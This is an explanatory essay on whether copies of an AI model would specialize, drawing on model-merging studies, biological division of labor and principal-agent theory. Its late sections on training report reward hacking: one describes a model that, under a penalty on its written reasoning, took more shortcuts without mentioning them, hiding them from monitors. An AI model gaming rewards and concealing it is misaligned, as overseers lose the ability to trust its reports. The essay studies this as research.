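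In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported a different way for a model to change itself. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), they gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found the internal pattern that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern. This raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, or about 32 more correct answers. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports that the researchers also had models repair deliberately broken versions of themselves, and that larger models were better at it.

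The improvement on the mathematics problems came from correcting a bad habit, not from storing new knowledge. That kind of change would be worth sharing with every copy. The experiment didn't test the separate problem of recording knowledge in the weights, such as a hospital's billing rules.

### Merging what copies have learned

Instead of training one model on everybody's experience, a developer could let copies learn separately and then merge their weights. Let θ₀ be the weights they all start with and θᵢ the weights of copy i after it has learned its job. The difference, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, is that copy's task vector. In the simplest method, the merged model is

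θ = θ₀ + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

where λ sets how strongly the changes count. *USA* (2026), a paper on training models so that they merge better, explains why this can work at all. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in a connected region of good solutions, so a mixture of their weights need not destroy what they have learned.

But the changes can conflict. If learning accounting raises one weight by 0.08 and learning surgery lowers it by 0.06, averaging the two raises it by only 0.01, and the merged model loses most of both changes. Newer methods try to reduce such conflicts. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) merged five versions of a model with 3 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a different area, such as mathematics, coding or safety:

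| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five separate specialists | 48.46 |
| Merged with TIES, an earlier method | 36.77 |
| Merged with the paper's fixed method | 45.38 |
| Merged, with added task-specific parts chosen as needed | 47.61 |

The fixed method kept about 94% of the specialists' average score. The last version kept 98%, but did so by leaving some of the specialization in place.

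Averages can also hide large losses on individual tasks. When *HR-Merge* (2026) used TIES to merge six versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the merged model kept at least 92% of the specialist's accuracy on five tasks but only 83.6% on the sixth. Adding back a small part of what the merge had removed recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026), which built a benchmark of 100 image tasks, warns that some tasks can suffer badly even when average accuracy stays high. For a hospital, a merged model that is slightly better at billing but much worse at checking prescriptions would not be an improvement.

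Merging becomes less useful as the number of specialists grows. In tests of customer support models, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found that merging several specialists worked less well than training one model on all the tasks, and that merging four specialists instead of three didn't raise the average score. Even merging a specialist with its own base model involved a trade-off. On public tests, raising the specialist's share from 30% to 50% improved the average score on its own task from 49.7 to 57.1 but lowered the score on other tasks from 29.6 to 27.5.

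It is also unclear how long copies should learn separately before a developer merges them. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging fully trained specialists worked no better than merging specialists that had gone through their training data once. It explains that models are easier to merge when they stay close to their common starting point, which would favor frequent merging. But *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the best training time depends on the merging method. With methods that discard part of each specialist's changes before merging, it helped to train the specialists past the point where they did best on their own.

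These experiments merge models that learned different tasks. A thousand copies that all do hospital billing would probably change their weights in more similar ways, so the changes should conflict less. But the copies would still learn conflicting local rules. If one hospital requires approval for purchases over $500 and another for purchases over $5,000, the merged model can follow both rules only if its context identifies the hospital it is working for.

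Capacity could become a problem too. At nine local facts a day, one copy collects about 164,000 tokens a year. A thousand copies collect 164 million, which is tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a large model's training data. But Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is 7 million digital workers. That many copies would collect more than a trillion tokens a year, nearly all of them useless to any given copy.

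### Competing owners

Some copies shouldn't share what they know, even if they could share it perfectly. Suppose a hospital and an insurer use the same general model. The hospital's copy learns which arguments get a claim approved, and the insurer's copy learns which claims deserve a closer look. Each organization would lose if the other's copy knew what its own copy had learned. Hospitals also have to protect their patients' privacy, and many companies profit from methods their competitors don't know.

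Patel expects AI companies to push for access anyway, because models that learn from use will improve fastest if customers let the companies train on their work. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests the companies may offer discounts to customers who agree, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. Pooling would also create a security problem, because a malicious user could try to teach the shared model something harmful that would then reach everyone who uses it.

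If the knowledge stays with one customer, it can tie that customer to the provider. Patel compares changing providers to firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organization and training a new one from scratch. Marshall's head clerk could demand higher pay for the same reason, but here the AI provider can demand it. A hospital that keeps its local knowledge in ordinary files can take them to another provider, which is a reason to prefer files even if changing the weights works somewhat better.

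Separate weights for every customer may also be expensive to run. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only if it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but one person's version might need over a hundred times as much compute for the same work. Adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the base model unchanged, could avoid much of this extra compute if they can hold enough of what the model learns.

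### Whether copies would need an economy

If developers overcome the technical problems, copies might seem to have no use for markets. People need prices, contracts and property partly because they can't see into one another's minds, learn slowly, and lose much of what they know when they try to explain it. A copy that had mastered contract law could instead send the relevant weights to the others. On this view, a large group of copies would be more like one mind than a society, and its members would have no reason to trade.

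The merging experiments show that sending weights is not yet that simple. The recipient also has to check that new weights are safe and work with what it already has, much as a programmer checks a software library before relying on it. If some AI systems are dishonest, the others will still need contracts or some other protection against fraud.

A defender of the one-mind view can reply that copies don't need to exchange everything. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning professional skills that a general model already has. A copy would mainly have to learn who its colleagues and customers are and what they want, which may fit into a short summary. The billing example supports this, since a year of local facts takes up less than a fifth of a million-token window.

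However, even a short summary has to be the right one for the job. A general model can be the best available at almost every job, but each copy still needs the context of its particular job. One system could store the contexts of all jobs in files and switch between them, which is already possible. It is less clear whether a single set of weights could learn them all, because useful new contexts may appear faster than models gain the capacity to learn them. Even if models had that capacity, the hospital still wouldn't let the insurer's copy use the hospital's context.

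A single mind would still need prices of some kind. Hayek argued that even someone who had all the data for a small economy would give each scarce resource a number for its worth relative to the others, and use these numbers to make small adjustments rather than work out every decision from the beginning. A fully merged AI might not need contracts among its parts, but it would still have to decide whether an hour of computing is worth more in surgery or in billing.

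### One learner or many companies

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has suggested that advanced AI may start work without knowing how to do every job. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared such an AI to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. He thought a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

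Patel suggested that if copies of such a system learned all the jobs in the economy at the same time and combined what they knew, the resulting model could do everything, which he thought would amount to superintelligence even if the system never improved its own software. Sutskever agreed that rapid economic growth was possible, but he expected competition to produce specialists. One company might use a lot of compute and experience to become excellent at litigation, while another did the same in a different complicated field. Each would then have little reason to relearn what the other already knew.

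Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could assign a copy to every job before its competitors got started. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen.

Patel argues in a later essay that the leader has a further advantage, because the best model attracts the most users and learns the most from them. But even a company that won every market might not end up with one model. If merging continues to lose skill as the number of jobs grows, the company would have to keep separate weights for some jobs, and its copies would be specialists.

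## Why genetically identical cells and insects specialize

Almost every cell in a person's body carries the same genome, the full set of genetic instructions for building and running that body. A nerve cell and a liver cell both got theirs by copying, much as two copies of an AI model get their weights, but neither can do the other's work. Some insects and sea animals also form colonies of genetically identical individuals with different bodies and jobs. So at least in living things, there are reasons to specialize besides the difficulty of acquiring instructions, and they still apply when the instructions can be copied.

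### Accelerating returns

A group of cells has to survive and reproduce. Michod and his coauthors (2006) argue that trade-offs between these two tasks led cells to specialize as germ cells, which produce the next generation, or body cells, which keep the group alive. In their model, a group's fitness is its survival multiplied by its reproduction, because a group that manages only one leaves no descendants.

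Suppose a group has two cells with one unit of effort each, and effort x on a task yields x^a. If one cell works only on survival and the other only on reproduction, each task yields 1 and the group's fitness is 1 · 1 = 1. If both cells split their effort equally, each task gets two contributions of 0.5^a, and fitness is

(2 · 0.5^a) · (2 · 0.5^a) = 4 · 0.25^a

| a | Two specialists | Two generalists |
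|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

When a is above 1, returns accelerate, so doubling the effort more than doubles the result and specialists outperform generalists. Generalists do better when a is below 1, because returns diminish.

With accelerating returns, complete specialization gives the highest fitness. If a is 2 and each cell puts three quarters of its effort into one task and a quarter into the other, fitness is about 0.39, which is better than an even split but far below the 1 that complete specialization gives. Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, likewise found that natural selection favors extreme forms of division of labor, in which some individuals depend completely on the help of others.

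Becker and Murphy's model of human workers has the same form, with 1 + θ in place of a. Their workers get accelerating returns because each one learns separately. *Losing out to improve group fitness* (Kramer and Kümmerli, 2021) traces the biological idea back to Adam Smith's argument about dexterity. But cells inherit their instructions instead of learning them, so their accelerating returns must have another source.

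In *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) describe two reasons for identical cells to specialize. One is that a task can take a lot of energy before it produces anything. In the volvocine algae, a group of green algae that live as single cells or colonies, a cell has to grow to the size of a daughter colony before it can reproduce. As a made-up example, suppose this growth takes 4 units of energy and every further unit yields one offspring. A cell that puts 10 units into reproduction then has 6 offspring, while two cells that put in 5 units each have only 2 between them. The growth resembles a worker's training, since it is worthwhile only if the cell makes enough use of it. Copying the genome doesn't help, because each cell still has to grow.

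Tasks may also interfere with each other. Cyanobacteria live by photosynthesis, which releases oxygen, and oxygen destroys the enzymes they use to capture nitrogen. Some species therefore grow as chains in which sterile cells capture nitrogen and the other cells photosynthesize and reproduce.

Some experimental evidence suggests that trade-offs of this kind can evolve quickly. Bernardes, John and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*, exposed green algae to a predator for 500 generations. The algae that came to grow in groups had a trade-off between survival and reproduction that can allow two specialists together to do better than two generalists.

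### Specialists without accelerating returns

Specialization can raise a group's fitness even when returns diminish. Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012) developed a general method for finding when it does, and Cooper and colleagues applied it to reproduction. They start with a group in which every cell divides its effort the same way, then let some cells help slightly more and others slightly less, and calculate whether the group's fitness rises.

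A group of cells can gain from specialization if some cells are already better placed for a task. In a branching colony, a cell with three neighbors receives more help than a cell with two, so the group gains if the first reproduces more and the second helps more. This can work even if the cells differ only in position.

Fitness can also rise if most of the help goes to the cells that reproduce. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four cells in a ring. Each cell keeps a third of the survival benefits it produces and gives a third to each neighbor. Its contribution to the group's fitness is its reproductive output times the survival benefits it receives.

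With a = 1, four generalists score 4 · ½ · ½ = 1. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring, each reproducer gets a third of each neighbor's output, and the group scores 2 · ⅔, or about 1.33. Specialists score higher because the reproducers receive two thirds of all the help. If each cell shared its output equally among all four, the reproducers would receive only half, and specialists and generalists would tie, as in the two-cell example. In the ring, complete specialists beat generalists when a is above about 0.79.

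Yanni and colleagues found that specialists needed accelerating returns when every cell shared with every other. Cooper and colleagues show that, even in a fully mixed group, specialists can win with constant or diminishing returns if a helper's work benefits the average other member sufficiently more than it benefits the helper.

But the cells have to coordinate. Suppose each cell in the two-cell example chooses its role by tossing a coin. Half the time both choose the same role, so one task goes undone and fitness is zero. The specialists' average score falls to 0.5, so they beat the generalists only if a is above 1.5. In a group of ten, where the roles usually split more evenly, a has to be above about 1.08. Cooper and colleagues show that if cells choose roles at random, specialists can't beat generalists without accelerating returns, whatever the group's structure.

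Cells in a chain of cyanobacteria coordinate by signaling to one another. Such signals would have had to exist before the division of labor or evolve along with it. Cooper and colleagues therefore think accelerating returns may be the more likely origin of specialized cells, since they can lead to specialization without coordination.

### Germ and body cells in Volvox

*Volvox carteri*, a volvocine alga, has only two types of cell: large germ cells and small body cells that stay body cells until they die. Both types have the full genome, but *Cell-Type Transcriptomes of the Multicellular Green Alga Volvox carteri* (Matt and Umen, 2017) found extensive differences in which genes are active in each. Body cells made more use of younger genes particular to the alga's own lineage, while germ cells had a more general pattern of gene activity and made more use of ancient genes.

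The switch between the two programs may be older than the colonies. Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod (2023) point out in *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* that single-celled organisms also have to divide their resources between survival and reproduction, and that they reproduce less under stress. Evolution may have reused the genes for this response in body cells, which would then be permanently in a state that their single-celled ancestors entered only under stress.

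### Siphonophore colonies

Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, look like single jellyfish but are colonies of many connected bodies, or zooids. Each colony starts as one embryo and adds genetically identical zooids by budding. According to *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution*, some species grow more than 30 meters long.

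Some zooids in a siphonophore colony swim, some digest food and others reproduce. They can specialize this way because a shared digestive cavity distributes food through the colony, so a swimming zooid doesn't need to catch any. *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora* explains that each zooid is a complete multicellular body and corresponds to an animal that lives alone in related species, although biologists have compared zooids to organs.

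In *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization*, Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this specialization in the genome of *Nanomia septata*, a species from the North Pacific. They identified 26,323 protein-coding genes. About one in seven of these (3,816) differed significantly in activity among the colony's tissues and stages of development, and nearly all of those were distinctive of a single type of body.

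The researchers found no feature of the genome that clearly explained the colony's complexity. For example, the gene families that control development in related animals had not expanded. The researchers may have missed some genes because they used a conservative method to identify them. But the evidence suggests that siphonophores got their many kinds of body mainly by using a fairly ordinary set of genes in different ways.

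### Soldiers in clonal colonies

Several parasites and insects produce soldiers that are genetically identical to the relatives they defend. Certain flukes (parasitic flatworms), for example, multiply inside a snail to form a colony of clones. *Association between parasite microbiomes and caste development and colony structure* describes two forms. The reproductive flukes are large, hardly move and have relatively small mouthparts. The soldiers are orders of magnitude smaller and don't produce the stage that infects the next host, but they move quickly and attack competing flukes with relatively large mouthparts. A body that is good at storing and producing young would be bad at chasing enemies through a snail.

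Defense may not be the soldiers' only job. *Save your host, save yourself* reports that in one group of flukes, colonies with soldiers produce more larvae even when there are no competitors in the snail.

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in moth eggs. *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum* describes how one wasp egg can develop into more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals. Most of the larvae feed on the growing caterpillar and become adults. Others become sterile soldiers with large jaws and attack competitors inside the caterpillar.

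The same genome can produce a larger proportion of soldiers when the colony needs them. Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste*, report that female soldiers become more numerous when other parasites invade. Male colonies lack this flexibility, at least in Japan. *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* found that genes alone determine the number of male soldiers there, so evolution can also fix the proportion in advance.

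Aphid females can reproduce without mating, so a colony may consist largely of one clone. *Functional Morphology and Defensive Behavior in a Social Aphid* examines a bamboo aphid whose soldiers have long horns and hind legs for their size. These soldiers crush the eggs of hoverflies, whose larvae eat aphids. A single soldier can also lift a newly hatched larva and may drop off the plant with it. Soldiers of another species, described in *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid*, repair the plant growth they live in by bursting their bodies to release a sticky plaster, and can't reproduce afterward.

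Evolution can favor such sacrifices because a soldier's identical sisters pass on the same genes. Cooper and West found that natural selection usually, though not always, favors division of labor when specialization is efficient and there is little conflict within the group. Biologists disagree about whether shared genes are enough to prevent conflict. Mutations can make initially identical cells compete. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* cites researchers who think organisms need further safeguards, such as setting aside the germ cells early in development.

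### The clonal raider ant experiments

The soldiers and the siphonophore zooids have different bodies, but clonal raider ants divide their work even when their bodies are practically the same. The species has no queens, and all the workers lay eggs at the same time without mating, so researchers can set up colonies of ants that are the same age and have nearly identical genes.

In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018), Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues kept such ants in groups of 1 to 16, marked each ant with paint and tracked it with cameras. They counted a group as dividing labor if its ants behaved differently from one another and each ant behaved consistently over time. Groups as small as six did this. In larger groups, individual ants were more specialized and the group's behavior was more varied. Ants in larger groups also lived longer and had more offspring, which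 grew faster.

The researchers could reproduce these patterns with a standard model in which ants respond to the needs of the colony. Each task has a stimulus, such as the hunger of the larvae, which grows until somebody does the task. An idle ant that notices the stimulus starts work with probability

s^η / (s^η + θ^η)

where s is the strength of the stimulus, θ is the ant's own threshold for that task, and η determines how sharply the ant responds. If η is 2 and s is 10, an ant with a threshold of 10 starts work half of the time, and one with a threshold of 20 a fifth of the time. The more sensitive ant therefore tends to start first. Its work reduces the stimulus, which makes the other ant even less likely to join in. Small differences can thus lead to steady roles, although neither ant is better at the job.

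In the researchers' model, most of the improvement in keeping conditions stable came from group size itself, and division of labor added a smaller amount. The researchers had expected division of labor to explain why larger groups did better, according to Princeton University's *Ant-y social* (2018). In *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants*, Ulrich (2019) reports that small colonies often left their larvae unattended, while larger ones almost never did.

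Larger groups of ants can leave their larvae unattended less often even if no ant specializes. Suppose each ant is with the larvae 70% of the time, independently of the others. The larvae are then unattended 30% of the time with one ant, 9% with two, and less than 0.1% with six.

A later experiment confirmed that near-identical ants can differ consistently. In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a dead ant of another species in colonies of four or eight raider ants, three times per colony. One ant met the intruder 14 times without trying to sting it, while another tried in 13 of its 18 encounters. Ants that defended the colony more in one trial tended to do so in the next, and this pattern was clearer in the larger colonies. Ants in colonies of eight also varied more, even when the researchers compared random sets of four from these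 colonies with whole colonies of four.

Thresholds aren't the whole explanation. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked 120 colonies, some uniform and some with an equal mix of two types of ant. If the types differed only in their thresholds, mixing them should have made their behavior more different. Large and small ants did behave more differently when mixed, but mixing young and old ants had no detectable effect, and ants from two genetic lines became more alike. The model could reproduce all three results once the researchers allowed some ants to work more efficiently than others and some larvae to demand more care. For example, efficient ants may do more of the work when they live with inefficient ones than they would among themselves.

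Individuals can even fall into different roles without having evolved to specialize. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* describes a model in which individuals look for food when hungry and share what they find. These two habits are enough to produce lasting differences in who does what. Division of labor among identical individuals therefore does not prove that the group gains from it.

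### How ordinary insect castes arise

In most colonies of ants, bees and wasps, the workers are relatives rather than clones, and the queen may have mated with several males. Full sisters share about three quarters of their genes by descent, while half sisters with the same mother share about a quarter. Workers in one colony can therefore differ in inherited tendencies as well as circumstances.

In *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants*, Psalti, Gohlke and Libbrecht (2021) assembled small ant colonies with workers from several sources and found that the added diversity helped the colonies produce young. Clones can't gain from genetic diversity, so the division of labor in ordinary colonies is a weaker guide to what identical workers would do.

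An insect's caste often depends more on food than on genes. A honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker depending on what the workers feed it. Clonal raider ants have no true queens, but some grow larger than the rest and become partly queen-like. According to *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment*, these larger ants have rudimentary eyes and at least four egg-producing tubes instead of two, and they forage less.

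An insect's job can change with age. In the 120 colonies of raider ants, one-month-old workers stayed closer to the nest than three-month-old ones. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* explains that termites that live inside their food supply often go through all the colony's tasks as they age and may end up reproducing. Termites that have to leave the nest to find food develop along separate paths toward reproduction or support.

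Position matters especially for cells. A cell in a branching colony could take its role from how many neighbors it has or from the local concentration of a nutrient, without any information about the colony as a whole.

Larger colonies seem to make ant castes diverge further. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, compared 546 species of ant. In some, workers are about as large as queens and can reproduce sexually, while in others they are sterile and 300 times smaller. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, found a similar effect on the number of worker castes. Smith's argument about the size of the market may explain these findings, since a large colony has enough work of each kind to keep a narrow specialist busy.

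But a body specialized for one task is hard to use for others. Some *Pheidole* ant workers have enlarged heads and a powerful bite, and *Positive geographic correlation between soldiers' weapon size and defensive prowess* notes that their work is usually limited to defense. Their heads stay large even if the colony suddenly needs more nurses.

Copies of an AI with the same weights can act differently when given different contexts, much as cells with the same genome differ in how they read it. Tasks that interfere with each other during training also resemble tasks that are incompatible within one cell. But a copy doesn't have to grow a body before it can work, and an operator can change its role at any time by replacing its context. The ant example also suggests caution about crediting a large team's success to roles its copies adopt by themselves, since the team may do well mostly because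 it has more workers.

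## Splitting jobs by how well they can be measured

Clonal ants can settle into different roles even when none is better at its job than the others would be. Employers can also have reason to give identical workers different jobs. Suppose a hospital clerk processes insurance claims and explains bills to worried patients. The hospital can count the claims, but it can't easily tell how well the clerk explains a bill. If it pays a bonus for each claim, the clerk may hurry patients off the phone. The hospital might do better with two equally able clerks, one of whom handles only claims.

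Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used principal-agent theory to work out when this is true in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The theory studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest when the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. With several tasks, pay also affects which ones the agent neglects.

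### Two tasks and one bonus

In a version with two tasks, the agent puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other. This effort is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the principal and costs the agent C(t₁, t₂). The agent does some work without any bonus, because people often enjoy working up to a point. The principal sees only a signal of each effort, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error with variance σᵢ². The wage is

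w = α₁ · x₁ + α₂ · x₂ + β

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are commissions. Errors in the signals make the wage uncertain, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. If the errors are independent, the best commissions maximize

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ · r · (α₁² · σ₁² + α₂² · σ₂²)

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The salary drops out because it only divides the total between the two parties.

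If effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring, the principal can set each commission separately:

αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r · Cᵢᵢ · σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value of a little more effort on task i, and Cᵢᵢ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on it rises. The commission is therefore lower when the signal is less reliable.

But tasks usually compete for the agent's time. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If the principal can't measure task 2 at all, the best commission on task 1 is

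α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The bottom of the fraction accounts for risk. The top is the value of more work on task 1 minus the value of the work on task 2 that it displaces.

Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5 for the clerk. Without a bonus, the clerk puts 4 units of effort into claims and 4 into helping patients. A unit of effort on claims is worth 3 to the hospital, and a unit on helping patients is worth 4. The hospital can count claims perfectly, so σ₁² is 0.

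| Commission on claims | Effort on claims | Effort on patients | Value to the hospital | Extra cost to the clerk | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 0.7 | 28.7 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 30.7 | 2.7 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 |

A commission of 3, the full value of work on claims, would be right for a clerk who only worked on claims. In this job, which also includes helping patients, it is worse than no commission, and the best commission under the formula is 3 − 4 · 0.5 = 1. If helping patients were worth 6 per unit instead of 4, the best commission would be zero, even though the hospital can count claims without error.

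Bonuses do even more harm when the agent cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided between tasks. Any bonus for claims then leads the clerk to put all their effort into claims. If helping patients is essential, the hospital should pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although anyone can check the date. The builder would finish faster by cutting back on courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to put in a contract. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

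### Two jobs with different pay

Suppose the hospital has two such clerks. Each willingly does 8 units of work in total, and doing d more units costs a clerk d²/2. If both clerks do both tasks, the hospital has to pay fixed wages and gets 16 units of work, say 8 on claims and 8 on patients.

If one clerk does only claims, the hospital can pay that clerk the full commission of 3 without hurting patients. The other clerk gets a fixed wage and spends all 8 units on patients. The claims clerk then does 11 units. The 3 additional units are worth 9 to the hospital and cost the clerk 4.5, so the hospital and the clerk together gain 4.5, even though neither clerk has learned anything or become faster.

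Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version for two identical agents and many small tasks. The principal should never make both agents responsible for the same task, since both would bear the risk of its measurement errors. Unless all the tasks are equally easy to measure, one agent should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives, and the other should get the rest, with strong incentives and more work.

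Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), applies this to schools. When schools reward teachers for their students' test results, teachers may neglect social skills and other things the tests leave out. One proposal is to have some teachers specialize in these skills, without holding them responsible for test results.

An employer can't always separate tasks this way. The person who processes a claim decides both how fast and how carefully to do it, so speed and care can't be assigned to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates the employer's freedom to divide tasks. They also point out an advantage of having two people do similar work. If both handle claims and an insurer's computer fails, both will process fewer claims that week, and the hospital can tell that neither was lazy.

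### What workers do when nobody checks quality

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. During some periods, the workers could earn a bonus for output worth about 40% of their base pay. The managers checked quality only lightly and couldn't trace a defect to a particular worker, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit.

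With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour on average, and their defect rate rose by 72.4%. Nearly all of both increases came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. They had probably been working close to their limit before the experiment.

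Earlier studies had found weaker effects or none. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers in many of those studies knew somebody could see the quality of their work. In a study of windshield installers on piece rates, for example, workers had to redo faulty installations at their own expense. An earlier experiment at one of the five factories found no loss of quality from an output bonus on work whose quality managers could observe. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its reviewers for punctual reports, they worked faster and gave editors equally good recommendations, but their anonymous reports to the articles' authors got slightly shorter.

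A bonus can also lead workers to fake results. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. According to Holmstrom, the fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where test results had become important to schools' standing, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools.

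Holmstrom describes such cases with a measure x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is useful work and e₂ is manipulation. The employer values only e₁ but has to pay for both. Suppose each costs the worker half the square of the effort. With a commission of α, the worker puts α into each, and the value left after costs is α − α², which is highest at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the cost of the manipulation cancels the net gain from the useful work.

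These studies and scandals support the claim that rewards shift effort, but they don't test whether splitting jobs solves the problem. Anderson and Schmittlein's study of the electronics industry, which both Holmstrom's lecture and the 1991 paper discuss, comes a little closer. It examined why some companies sold through their own employees and others through independent representatives. Companies were more likely to use employees where managers found it hard to evaluate individual performance. The employees earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products, while the representatives earned commission and could also sell for other manufacturers. This correlation fits the theory, but companies may have had other reasons for their choices.

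### Rewards in training

A hospital has no reason to offer a running copy of an AI model a bonus for each claim it processes. Rewards matter mainly during training, and the copy's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so the bonus wouldn't teach it anything. An instruction to process as many claims as possible might make the copy careless, but the hospital can write a better instruction.

A copy also differs from the clerk because it needs no compensation for risk, so r is zero, and has no fixed stock of effort to divide among tasks. If patients have to wait because the copies are busy with claims, the hospital can run another copy, as long as it can pay for the compute. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion, and in the example the best commission was only a third of the full value even though the clerk faced no risk. The analysis does require some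 conflict between the measured task and the unmeasured one. This conflict comes largely from limited time when people do the work, but training can also create it in copies, if changes to the weights that raise the measured score make the model worse at something nobody measures.

The commission formula doesn't apply directly to AI models. A clerk weighs a bonus against the effort of earning it, so halving the bonus leads to less extra work. Training a model involves no such tradeoff, so halving all its rewards would at most slow its learning. To weaken the incentives, a developer has to stop training earlier or penalize the model for moving too far from its previous behavior.

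Manipulation may be a bigger problem with AI than with people. Holmstrom mentions that workers may dislike it on moral grounds, which makes it more costly to them. If manipulation cost a quarter as much in the example above, the best commission would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Developers can also try to make manipulation impossible, such as by stopping a model from changing the tests that grade its programs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should rely on restrictions most where they can't measure performance well enough to reward it.

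### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it partly to check for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing what the developer wanted. This works only if the reasoning reveals the shortcuts, and it is hard to measure how often it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect of applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning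 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

When the reasoning was not visible in a comparable run, so the penalty could no longer act on it directly, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This resembles paying a fixed wage for the task that is hard to measure, while still rewarding the model's answers. That run also suggests that a developer can sometimes keep two incentives apart even when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. But it was only one small run, and a penalty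 on answers could still affect the reasoning in other cases.

Anthropic has accidentally trained models on their written reasoning more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that these incidents can give a misleading picture of current models. Researchers might take a model's bad behavior for an honest mistake because its reasoning doesn't mention any bad intention. The essay adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading models' reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

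### When one role's reward changes another role

A bonus for the clerk who processes claims doesn't change how the other clerk talks to patients. With copies of one model, it can. If a developer rewards copies in the claims role for every approved claim, training changes the weights that the copies in the patient role use as well. For a small training step, the effect on the patient role is roughly

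η · (g₁ · g₂)

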